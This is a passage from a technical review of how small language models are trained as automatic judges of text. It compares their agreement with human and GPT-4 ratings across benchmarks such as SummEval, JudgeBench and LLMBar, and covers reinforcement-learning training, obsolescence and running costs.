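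The GPT models were also at a disadvantage. Alpha falls when a judge is stricter or more generous than the annotators. The trained judge could learn from hundreds of these annotators' scores how often they gave a 2, while the GPT models had at most a few examples. The only prompt that Wang and Lee print lists the six criteria without defining them, so if the GPT models received the same prompt, they had no definition of "interpretability". Adding examples lowered agreement almost to chance when it should have raised it, which suggests a problem with the set-up rather than a limit of the models.

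Wang and Lee don't report how closely the annotators agreed with each other, so it is unclear how close 0.577 is to the level of agreement between humans. They also give no separate results for clarity or relevance.

A more convincing comparison would keep all answers to a question, and all copies of them, together in either the training set or the test set. The GPT models would get the same training ratings, either for fine-tuning or for correcting their scores, and new annotators would rate the test answers. If the small judge still agreed more closely with the human ratings, it would have learned something general about the quality of these answers. If its advantage appeared only with the original annotators' scores, it would mostly have learned how those annotators rate. That may still suit an organisation that wants to score texts as its own staff would.

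Local training does seem to help on another task. Wang and Lee used the same method to label the emotion in short texts and reached an accuracy of 0.816, or 0.782 without augmentation, compared with 0.518 for the best GPT model.

Local ratings can also cover the four SummEval criteria. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), a study of cooperation between language models, trained a judge on SummEval's human scores, again with a loss on the scores alone. Training reduced the judge's errors in rating relevance on held-out summaries, but a smaller error alone is weak evidence that the judge can tell good summaries from bad ones.

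The source of the labels probably matters more than leaving out the critique. In *PHUDGE*, Deshwal and Chawla (2024) trained the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 to output only a score, using the Feedback Collection that GPT-4 wrote for Prometheus. Their loss was the squared error, which penalizes mistaking a 2 for a 5 more than mistaking it for a 3. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with GPT-4's labels for new rubrics, compared with 0.88 for Prometheus 2 7B, but only 0.37 with FLASK's human scores, compared with 0.54 for Prometheus 2 7B.

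### How reinforcement learning trains a judge

Reinforcement learning needs a correct verdict for each example but no critique to copy. Suppose the judge has to choose between the bridge summary and the version that leaves out the closure, and the label says that the first is better. Training then goes through these steps:

1. The judge evaluates the pair several times with random sampling. Each time, it writes out its reasoning and then a verdict.
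2. A program compares each verdict with the label and gives a reward, such as 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program compares each reward with the others for the same pair: advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Training makes evaluations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A penalty usually keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.
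5. The updated judge moves on to the next examples.

If two of five evaluations are correct, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each correct evaluation then has an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.82. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the judge learns only from pairs that it gets right some of the time but not always. This version of the method is called group relative policy optimisation. Unlike in direct preference optimisation on a fixed dataset, the judge keeps producing new evaluations as it improves, so training targets its current mistakes.

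The program checks only the verdict. A judge that guesses between two texts is right half the time, and when it is right, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Over thousands of examples, useful reasoning should earn more reward because it leads to the correct verdict more often, but a high reward does not guarantee that any particular critique is sound.

### Three judges from 2025

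In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided human labels by building pairs of answers in which one should be worse. For 17,000 chat prompts, a model produced the worse answer by altering the instruction and answering the altered version. In the bridge example, it might summarise the council meeting instead of the decision. For another 5,000 pairs, the worse answer was a maths solution with the wrong result. The smaller J1 judge and EvalPlanner 8B are both based on Llama 3.1 8B, and EvalPlanner 8B learned from the same 22,000 pairs through direct preference optimisation.

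| Accuracy, % | Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | o1-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 71.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 64.2 |

JudgeBench counts a verdict as correct only if the judge is right with the answers in both orders, so guessing scores 25%, compared with about 50% on the other tests. J1, which was trained by reinforcement learning, beats EvalPlanner, which was trained by direct preference optimisation, on all four tests. Both use the same base model and data, so this is good evidence that reinforcement learning works better.

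PPE Preference is the best measure of agreement with people, because it consists of 10,200 choices that visitors to a website made between chatbot answers. J1 8B agrees with only 60.3% of them, 4 points more than before training. The 70-billion-parameter J1, which was already strong before training, improved by 7.2 points on PPE Correctness, where the better answer is objectively correct, but by just 0.4 on PPE Preference.

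Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores one text at a time from 0 to 10, rewarding it when the better answer of a pair got the higher score. This teaches the judge to rank texts, but nothing in the training links a 7 to a written description of a 7. Accuracy on PPE Preference was 54.9% with one score per answer and 60.1% with the average of 32 scores.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained JudgeLRM, which has versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to score two answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 scored the answers in its 100,000 training examples. The reward adds up 1 point for the correct format, 2 for putting the answers in GPT-4's order (or −1.5 for failing to), up to 1 for scores close to GPT-4's, and 0.2 for a gap between the scores at least as wide as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 gave 4 and 8, a judge that gives 5 and 8 receives 3.6 points, and one that gives 8 and 4 receives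 −0.5.

| Agreement, % | With GPT-4 | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by imitation | 83.6 | 70.6 |
| JudgeLRM 3B | 83.7 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained by imitation | 82.0 | 73.6 |
| JudgeLRM 7B | 83.7 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | – | 78.7 |

Reinforcement learning on GPT-4's labels barely improved agreement with GPT-4 but raised agreement with people by 5 to 7 points, which is more encouraging than the pattern in Prometheus 2. The comparison may not isolate the effect of the training method, because in the example that Chen, Hu and colleagues print, the judge trained by imitation gives its scores before its reasons, whereas JudgeLRM reasons first.

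The improvement also depended on the kind of question. Chen, Hu and colleagues estimated what share of pairs in each of five categories needed reasoning to judge. JudgeLRM 7B beat the imitation-trained judge by 4.5 points on F1, a measure related to accuracy, in a category where 29% of pairs needed reasoning. It had no advantage in office tasks, where only 7% did. The other three categories fit the same trend, though five categories are few.

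Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, tested JudgeLRM on other benchmarks and found weaker results. It scored 75.2% on RewardBench, compared with 85.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version of their own judge, RM-R1. They first trained RM-R1 to imitate 8,700 examples of reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, then used reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs. RM-R1 first classifies each question as chat or reasoning. It writes its own rubric for chat questions before comparing the answers, while for reasoning questions it solves the problem and checks the answers against its solution.

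The imitation stage matters mainly for chat. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 86.3% to 94.4% but lowered it on ordinary chat from 95.8% to 92.5%. Adding the imitation stage and the prompt for rubrics brought chat back to 95.3%. In one example from Chen, Li and colleagues, the judge without the imitation stage preferred a neat list of sickle-cell symptoms that included doubtful ones. Its rubric covered relevance, completeness and clarity but not accuracy. The full RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer.

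### Correct answers and matters of degree

RM-R1's results on RM-Bench show that the method can affect the two kinds of question differently. Some versions of RM-R1 start from a general Qwen model, and others start from a Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length.

| RM-Bench accuracy, % | Chat | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 7B, from a general model | 66.6 | 67.0 |
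| RM-R1 7B, from a reasoning model | 64.0 | 83.9 |
| RM-R1 14B, from a general model | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| RM-R1 14B, from a reasoning model | 71.8 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.2 | 67.5 |

Starting from a reasoning model raises the judge's score by 15 to 17 points in maths and lowers it by 3 to 4 in chat. In maths, longer reasoning lets the judge work out the answer, and the label is almost always right. There is no solution to work out when rating coherence, and annotators often disagree about whether a text deserves a 3 or a 4. When the label is wrong or arbitrary, training penalises good evaluations along with bad ones.

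Later judges have moved further toward checkable tasks. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained FARE, a judge with 8- and 20-billion-parameter versions, on 2.5 million examples. They found reinforcement learning impractical at that scale and used a simpler loop, in which the judge evaluates each example four times, a program keeps one evaluation with the correct verdict, if there is one, and the judge learns to imitate it. On JudgeBench, FARE 8B scored 55.7%, ahead of J1 8B at 42.0%, RM-R1 14B at 46.9% and Selene Mini at 21.1%, but far behind GPT-5 at 84.9%. Part of FARE's lead comes from its newer base model family, since Qwen3-8B scored 52.3% with only a prompt. The training data include single ratings from 1 to 5, but the seven main benchmarks test only choosing between answers, finding errors in reasoning steps and checking correctness.

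None of the main tests of J1, JudgeLRM, RM-R1 or FARE compares a judge's scores with human ratings of coherence, fluency or relevance. The evidence that reinforcement learning helps with these qualities is therefore thin, although the method itself can handle graded scores. *DramaChain Bench* (2026) used average human scores to train judges of short video dramas and their storyboards. Its main reward is based on

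reward = 1 − |judge's score − human score| / 4

A judge that gives a 4 when people average 3.5 receives a reward of 0.875. The study gave less weight to items on which people disagreed strongly, or left them out. Its judges have 27 and 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to small judges of text. The reward can also encourage cautious scores, because when a judge can't determine whether a text deserves a 2 or a 5, a score in between avoids the largest possible loss. *FairJudge* (2026) also uses a reward that falls as the gap between scores grows, but uses it to make the judge's quick scores match its own fuller evaluations. This improves the judge's consistency, but not necessarily its agreement with people.

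Another option is to break a quality into yes-or-no questions, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for rubrics in general. For coherence, one question might be whether every pronoun has a clear referent, and the reversed bridge summary would fail it. A yes-or-no answer is easier to check than a score of 3, but people would still have to confirm that the answers together match what readers mean by coherence.

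The main training methods differ in where their labels come from, and therefore in what the judge learns to reproduce.

| Judge | Source of labels | Amount of data | What the judge learns to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 | GPT-4 | 100,000 scored answers and 200,000 pairs | GPT-4's critiques and the scores it was writing for |
| Selene Mini | People and models, with critiques by a model | 577,000 examples | The labelled verdict, and a preference for its critique over one defending a wrong verdict |
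| Wang and Lee's judge | Expert annotators | 679 answers with two sets of scores, before augmentation | Those annotators' scores, including their strictness |
| J1 | The way each pair was made | 22,000 pairs | A choice of the answer designed to be better |
| JudgeLRM | GPT-4 | 100,000 pairs | The order and approximate size of GPT-4's scores |
| RM-R1 | Preference datasets, with some reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | 64,000 pairs and 8,700 pieces of reasoning | The preferred answer, with reasoning first modelled on the larger models |
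| FARE | People, large models and known solutions | 2.5 million examples | Its own evaluations that reached the labelled verdict |

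## Trained small judges compared with large proprietary models

Makers of small judges often report that theirs match or beat a large proprietary model, usually on tests they chose themselves. The strength of the claim also depends on which proprietary model they used. Kim, Shin and colleagues compared the first Prometheus with GPT-4, Atla compared Selene Mini with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, and Pombal and colleagues put M-Prometheus ahead of GPT-4o only for translated books. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports over 90% agreement with GPT-4 for its judge, which has 7 to 33 billion parameters, but GPT-4 also wrote the judge's training labels. Wang and Lee chose newer models, including GPT-5-mini, and compared them mainly on questions about one prison service.

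### Four judges on one another's tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024; published in Findings of ACL, 2025) ran four trained judges from 2023 on one another's tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, the first Prometheus scores one answer at a time, and Auto-J does both. GPT-4 labeled the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, and people labeled the PandaLM and Auto-J tests. The last column shows Pearson correlations, and the other columns show agreement with the labels.

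| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus's single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.636 |
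| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

On its own test, Prometheus beats GPT-4 at judging answers that GPT-4 wrote to match intended scores. Each of the other judges comes within 7 points of GPT-4 on its own test.

The small judges do much worse in formats they weren't trained on. When Prometheus had to choose directly between two answers, it agreed with the labels on only 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54.2%, still well below GPT-3.5. JudgeLM and PandaLM did poorly when they had to score single answers, with correlations of about 0.4. All four judges were trained on conversations with a single question and answer. On MT-Bench, where conversations have several turns, they were right 49 to 55% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

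Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges had overfitted to their own evaluation formats. The judges seem to handle new material better when the format is familiar. On PandaLM's pairs, Auto-J did better than PandaLM itself, and JudgeLM scored less than a point below PandaLM.

### When the wrong answer is better written

LLMBar is a set of answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In its four adversarial subsets, the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. If the instruction were to summarise a council's decision to close a bridge, the correct answer might be one blunt sentence and the wrong one an elegant paragraph about the bridge's history.

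| Accuracy, % | JudgeLM 7B | PandaLM 7B | Auto-J 13B | Prometheus 7B | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 93.5 |
| Neighbor | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 64.2 |
| GPTInst | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 76.6 |
| GPTOut | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 76.6 |
| Manual | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 75.0 |

The last four rows are the adversarial sets. The trained judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on them, below the 50% expected from guessing on all four. A judge that is right on only a fifth of the pairs is usually responding to a difference between the answers but choosing the wrong one. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, but it still chose correctly in 64% to 77% of cases.

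If a judge prefers well-written answers regardless of their content, its relevance scores partly measure fluency. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to score the two separately.

### Prompts that make little difference

A user can tell a general model to judge one aspect of a text and ignore the rest. Huang and colleagues tested whether two trained judges, Auto-J and Prometheus, respond to such instructions. They used prompts that named a specific aspect, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, then repeated the test with the judges' ordinary prompts.

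The specific prompt hardly changed the results. In detecting invented content in summaries, which is close to what SummEval calls consistency, Auto-J was right 53.1% of the time with the specific prompt and 53.5% with the ordinary one. Prometheus 7B scored 44.5% and 46.6%, and GPT-4 scored 72.0% with the specific prompt. The results also changed little for question answering, dialogue and toxicity, where the specific prompt made Auto-J and Prometheus slightly worse.

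The study treats this as evidence that the judges no longer understand general instructions. But in the same study, Auto-J's accuracy on pairs that test safety was 86.9% with the specific prompt and 71.8% with the ordinary one, so in that case the judge clearly used the instruction.

Other changes to the prompt didn't help the trained judges either. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format when asked to explain their reasons first. Adding a few worked examples lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's pairs from 68.2% to 41.1%. On the same pairs, asking for reasons first raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 1.3 points, and worked examples lowered it by 10.9. The contrast Huang and colleagues draw with large gains for the proprietary models is therefore less clear than they suggest.

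### The classifier explanation

Huang and colleagues offer one explanation for all these failures. Fine-tuning on a single task, they argue, turns a general model into a classifier, which assigns labels to one kind of input and has lost the ability to do anything else. To support this, they used each judge's training data to train three new models:

- Vicuna 7B, writing its verdict as text like an ordinary judge
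- Vicuna 7B with a new output layer that gives only a label or a score
- DeBERTa, an older kind of model about a twentieth of the size, with the same kind of output layer

The three judges scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, and their correlations with the labels on Prometheus's test were 0.826, 0.846 and 0.835. DeBERTa fell far behind only on Auto-J's pairs, perhaps because many of those texts exceed its limit of 512 tokens. The ability to write text therefore added almost nothing to the scores on most of these tests.

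The three models also gave nearly the same scores. On Prometheus's test, their correlations with one another were between 0.95 and 0.98, but their correlations with GPT-4 were only about 0.63. A rough calculation shows why this matters. If two judges make unrelated errors, the correlation between them should be about the product of their correlations with the labels:

Text-writing Vicuna and GPT-4: 0.826 × 0.742 = 0.61 expected, 0.63 observed

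Text-writing Vicuna and label-only Vicuna: 0.826 × 0.846 = 0.70 expected, 0.96 observed

The trained models therefore share most of their errors with one another and hardly any with GPT-4. This fits the idea that they learned the same shortcuts from the same data. It is weaker evidence that they have lost all other abilities, because a model can match a classifier on a narrow test and still have abilities the test doesn't require.

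DeBERTa also beat all four judges on every adversarial set in LLMBar, although it scored above 50% on only one. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained to write fluent text may come to prefer it when they judge. They still see a use for trained judges, and propose passing the cases a judge is unsure about to GPT-4.

### What later judges have fixed

One objection is that these judges date from 2023 and were trained on narrow data. The newer Prometheus 2 was trained on both scoring and ranking, with detailed criteria for each example (*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, 2025), and Selene Mini was also trained on classification. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes most trained judges as inflexible, but makes an exception for Prometheus 2 because it accepts a user's own criteria. Auto-J's results also suggest that varied training helps,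 since it was the only one of the four earlier judges trained on both scoring and ranking, and the only one that did reasonably well at both.

Small trained judges can still fail when the prompt format is unfamiliar. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had judges rate one answer at a time and checked whether the better answer of each pair scored higher. Prometheus 2 7B averaged 66% accuracy over ten sets of pairs with its usual kind of prompt, adapted to a scale of 1 to 10. Its accuracy was 0% when prompted for a bare number and 7% when prompted for "yes" or "no", because it did not follow either prompt. Phi-4, a general model with 14 billion parameters, scored 74%, 80% and 76% in the same three formats.

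Prometheus 2's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, still contained a usable assessment, since a simple classifier that read them reached 73%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Selene also handled all three formats, so training a judge doesn't necessarily make it this rigid. In practice, Prometheus 2 has to write its critique before a user can take the probabilities of the five scores, whereas G-Eval takes them straight after the prompt.

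Evidence is mixed on whether small judges can recognize well-written wrong answers. On EvalBiasBench, which tests for similar errors, Selene Mini was right on most pairs and Prometheus 2 7B on fewer than half, which suggests that better training can mostly fix the problem. Selene Mini also scored high overall on RewardBench, which includes pairs from LLMBar, but the overall score doesn't show how well it did on the adversarial pairs.

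The other two failures are harder to assess. Later studies report how well newer judges rate particular criteria, but the comparisons below don't repeat the most informative part of the earlier test, removing the criterion from the prompt to see whether the results changed. They also don't test whether worked examples help Prometheus 2 or Selene Mini.

### Independent comparisons

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct independent test of later judges, because the study needed a judge for short stories. Each story had a new event partway through and a rewritten ending. Three annotators rated 200 of the stories, a quarter with endings written by people and the rest with endings written by models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In these ratings, a story is "logical" if nothing in it contradicts itself, so one in which a plane crash kills everyone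 on board and the passengers then visit museums would fail. It is "rational" if its events connect, which is close to coherence, and "complete" if it keeps the key stages of the original plot. "Narrativity" depends on how many stages of a plot the story contains.

| Spearman correlation | Logical | Rational | Complete | Narrativity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene Mini 8B | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
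| M-Prometheus 14B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| One annotator | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Gemini 3 Flash, a proprietary model from Google, leads on every criterion, and neither small judge comes close to it on average. (The study reports an average of 0.25 for Selene Mini, which is the result if the minus sign is dropped.) With 200 stories, each correlation has a margin of error of more than 0.1, so the order of the two small judges could be reversed. The comparison with people also slightly favors the judges, because they are compared with the median of all three annotators, while each annotator is compared with the median of only the other two.

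In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared M-Prometheus 14B with Qwen3-Max, a proprietary model from their own company, Alibaba. Experts had scored 700 real chatbot conversations from 1 to 5 for user satisfaction. Agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for M-Prometheus, 0.73 for Qwen3-Max, and 0.62 for Qwen3-14B, a general model of the same size as M-Prometheus. The rubric gives a 5 for open praise and a 1 for insults, so the task was mostly to recognise a user's reaction, and these figures are weak evidence of how well the judges assess prose.

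The same study helps explain the weak result. M-Prometheus is fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B and always writes its reasons before its score. Without this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B had an alpha of 0.25 when it gave reasons first and 0.57 when it gave only a score. Training as a judge therefore recovered much, but not all, of the alpha lost by giving reasons first, and the base model with a shorter, score-only prompt did better than M-Prometheus.

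M-Prometheus did better on HelpSteer2, a public set of rated chatbot answers. Its alpha for coherence was 0.52, against 0.39 for Qwen3-Max. This is one of the few results in which a small trained judge beats a large and fairly recent proprietary model at judging a quality of the writing. However, it comes from 50 texts, and the Pearson correlations were closer, at 0.53 and 0.46. Qwen3-Max did better on correctness and complexity.

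Sun and colleagues propose another way to use a small model, without changing its weights or having it generate text. They run the model on a conversation twice, with a score of 5 at the end of the prompt and with a score of 1, and subtract one set of internal activations from the other. A small regression, fitted to the experts' ratings, converts the difference into a score. With Qwen3-14B, this method reached an alpha of 0.80, higher than Qwen3-Max's. As with Wang and Lee's judge, the small model had the advantage of several hundred ratings by the same experts, but its Pearson correlation was also higher (0.81 against 0.74), so its better agreement did not come only from matching their strictness.

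Selene Mini did no better than a general model of its size in a test by Girrbach and colleagues, which used pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked. Selene Mini scored each answer alone from 1 to 5, without a reference answer, and gave both answers the same score in 59% of pairs. When the scores differed, it agreed with GPT-4's ranking 57% of the time. A general Llama model with 8 billion parameters tied in only 43% of pairs and also agreed with GPT-4 in 57% of the rest. Phi-4 agreed in 78% of the pairs it did not tie. The rankings came from GPT-4 rather than people, but that should not have put Selene Mini at a particular disadvantage.

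Galtea, which sells evaluation software, tested the small judges Selene Mini, GLIDER and Flow Judge in *Exploring state-of-the-art LLMs as Judges*. Selene Mini and GLIDER agreed with human scores better than Flow Judge did on most of the general datasets. Galtea included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its safety tests, where both did far better than all the small judges, so it did not compare the small and large models on writing quality.

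A small judge can also match an older proprietary model and still judge poorly. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built 350 pairs of answers for *JudgeBench*, each with one correct answer and one containing a subtle error, and GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. The pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o because it wrote both answers. In later tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5 got most of the pairs right and did far better than Selene Mini.

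### Newer models and new questions

A judge learns from the output of models available when it is trained, but users will want it to evaluate later ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, a study for the 2026 ICLR conference, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They divided models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17 to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42 to 50%. Each model answered every problem 20 times. Each pair the judge compared contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so the judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

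They trained judges on 70,000 examples from one group or the other, using evaluations by GPT-4o. The results below are for judges trained with both imitation and direct preference optimisation, a method similar to Selene Mini's. All the questions were new to the judges. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge was right with the answers shown in either order, so guessing would score 25%.

| Base model | Training | Accuracy on older models' answers, % | Accuracy on newer models' answers, % |
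|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Older answers | 58.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Newer answers | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8 | 29.1 |
| Ministral 8B | Older answers | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| Ministral 8B | Newer answers | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 24B | None | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 24B | Older answers | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| Mistral 24B | Newer answers | 68.5 | 71.1 |

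Judges trained on older answers lost 3 to 6 points of accuracy on newer ones, and untrained models lost 3 to 5. Singh and colleagues take the trained judges' loss as a sign that judges become outdated, but for the two small judges, the newer pairs may simply be harder. The gain from retraining is better evidence that judges become outdated. Training on newer answers instead of older ones raised accuracy on the newer answers by 4 to 8 points, though never by more than 2 points with imitation alone.

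Retraining changed accuracy in evaluating older models by only −2.9 to +2.1 points. Judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts, so a developer who replaces a judge would need to re-run the old evaluations before comparing results.

Continuing to train the existing judge on newer answers takes less compute than full retraining. Singh and colleagues call this a good compromise, but their scores on new questions only partly support that. With direct preference optimisation, continued training gave the Llama judge about half of the gain from full retraining, the Mistral judge about a sixth, and the Ministral judge none.

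New questions lowered accuracy more than new models did. The trained judges in the table were 5 to 10 points less accurate on new questions than on fresh answers to questions from their training data. The gap was less than 2 points for the untrained models, so most of the trained judges' gap comes from familiarity with the questions. A developer who always uses the same set of questions could benefit from training the judge on them. Otherwise, a test that reuses training questions will overstate the judge's accuracy.

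Similarly trained judges did only about 1 point worse on newer models' answers to multiple-choice questions from many subjects, so the size of the effect depends on the task. Both datasets have objectively correct answers, and the judges were instructed to ignore style, length and fluency. The effect could be different for judges of writing quality. For example, a judge that learned to assess fluency from texts full of grammatical errors may struggle to compare texts from newer models, which make almost none.

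### What 100,000 evaluations cost

The cost formula from Laddha and colleagues shows what a small judge saves. The conversations that Sun and colleagues evaluated averaged 2,700 tokens of input, and a judge that gave reasons wrote about 200 tokens. In late 2025, Qwen3-Max cost 0.46 dollars per million input tokens and 1.80 per million output tokens:

100,000 × (2,700 × 0.46 + 200 × 1.80) / 1,000,000 = 160 dollars

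Sun and colleagues give 124 dollars, which covers only the input. For a judge on a rented graphics card, the cost depends on speed. M-Prometheus 14B got through 6,200 conversations an hour on an A100, a card for data centers that they price at 2 dollars an hour:

100,000 / 6,200 × 2 = 32 dollars

The table also shows the cost of processing the same amount of text with two proprietary models, at the prices in *Extraction of clinical findings from mammography and breast ultrasound reports* (2026).

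| Judge | Price | 100,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 input, $10.00 output | $875 |
| Qwen3-Max | $0.46 input, $1.80 output | $160 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.15 input, $3.50 output | $111 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | $2 an hour, 6,200 evaluations an hour | $32 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | $2 an hour, 7,300 evaluations an hour | $27 |

Prices change often, so a developer should repeat the calculation with current ones. A local judge also costs much less to run when its output is shorter. *JudgeLM* reports that its 7-billion-parameter version judges 5,000 samples in three minutes on eight A100 cards. At the same rental price, judging 100,000 samples would cost 16 dollars, though the samples may be shorter than these conversations.

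The saving shrinks when a user wants several scores for each text. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges for AI agents, had to run Prometheus 2 four times per item because that model can't score four criteria at once. If M-Prometheus also needs four runs, its cost rises to 129 dollars. Qwen3-Max could read the conversation once and write four critiques for 268 dollars. M-Prometheus would then cost about half as much as Qwen3-Max instead of a fifth, unless its software stores the shared part of the prompt between runs.

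Most of the saving comes from using a small model, not from training it as a judge. The prompted Qwen3-14B is slightly cheaper than M-Prometheus and agreed better with the experts on these conversations. For a test of 1,000 texts with one score each, using M-Prometheus instead of Qwen3-Max saves $1.28, which is less than the cost of the time needed to set up the GPU.

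## Agreement on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency

A judge's average agreement with people can hide large differences between criteria. A developer who wants summaries to read smoothly needs to know how well the judge scores fluency. In June 2026, Laddha and colleagues published results for each criterion separately. They prompted 16 general models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to score the 1,600 SummEval summaries on all four criteria, and compared the scores with the experts' ratings.

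### Small prompted judges

The table gives the Spearman correlations with the experts for the eight best judges.

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.619 | 0.555 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.492 | 0.382 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.599 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.370 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning (14B) | 0.571 | 0.486 | 0.492 | 0.367 |
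| Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.478 | 0.443 | 0.357 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.466 | 0.495 | 0.416 | 0.344 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.405 | 0.342 | 0.381 | 0.372 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning (3.8B) | 0.355 | 0.402 | 0.301 | 0.242 |

Of the four criteria, fluency has the lowest agreement for every judge except Phi-4-mini. Coherence has a higher correlation than consistency for six of the eight judges, although Laddha and colleagues describe consistency as the easiest criterion. With 1,600 summaries, gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance, but the gap of about 0.2 between coherence and fluency for the best judges is too large for that.

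Larger models improve mainly in their agreement on coherence. From Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-14B, the correlation rises by 0.13 for coherence but only 0.04 for relevance and 0.03 for consistency and fluency. The smallest models hardly agree with the experts. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an average correlation of −0.01 over the four criteria, and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion averaged 0.05. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Selene Mini, averaged 0.29.

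The criteria rank differently when Phi-4's agreement with human annotators is measured against the human ceiling, which is one SummEval expert's agreement with the other two. By Narayanan's figures for that ceiling, Phi-4 reaches 86% of it on coherence, 81% on relevance, 59% on consistency and 53% on fluency. The comparison is rough because the ceilings come from a separate analysis of the ratings, but it suggests that a small judge's consistency scores need nearly as much caution as its fluency scores.

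Laddha and colleagues also turned every score into a pass (4 or 5) or a fail and computed Cohen's kappa. By this measure, all eight judges agree with the experts most on consistency, with kappas of 0.24 to 0.53, while fluency ranges from 0.03 to 0.29. Kappa is low when a judge and the experts differ on which summaries deserve a 4 rather than a 3, even if the judge ranks the summaries fairly well. Phi-4-mini, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.405 for coherence but a kappa of 0.019. Qwen2.5-3B, which is not in the table, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.32, but its mean squared error was 3.9, so it was typically off by about 2 points on a 5-point scale.

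Longer reasoning did not clearly help. Laddha and colleagues compared 10-token verdicts with reasoning of up to 8,192 tokens, but only on questions with a correct answer. On SummEval, every judge had the 8,192-token limit, so the closest comparison is between Phi-4, which averaged 0.520, and its two reasoning versions, which averaged 0.479 and 0.489. The reasoning versions were slightly better on relevance and worse on the other three criteria. The models also differ in training, so reasoning length may not explain the lower averages.

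On MT-Bench conversations, by contrast, Phi-4-Reasoning correlated more strongly with the reference scores than Phi-4 did (0.57 versus 0.21). But those scores came from two large language models, so reasoning may have improved the judge's agreement with other models and not with people.

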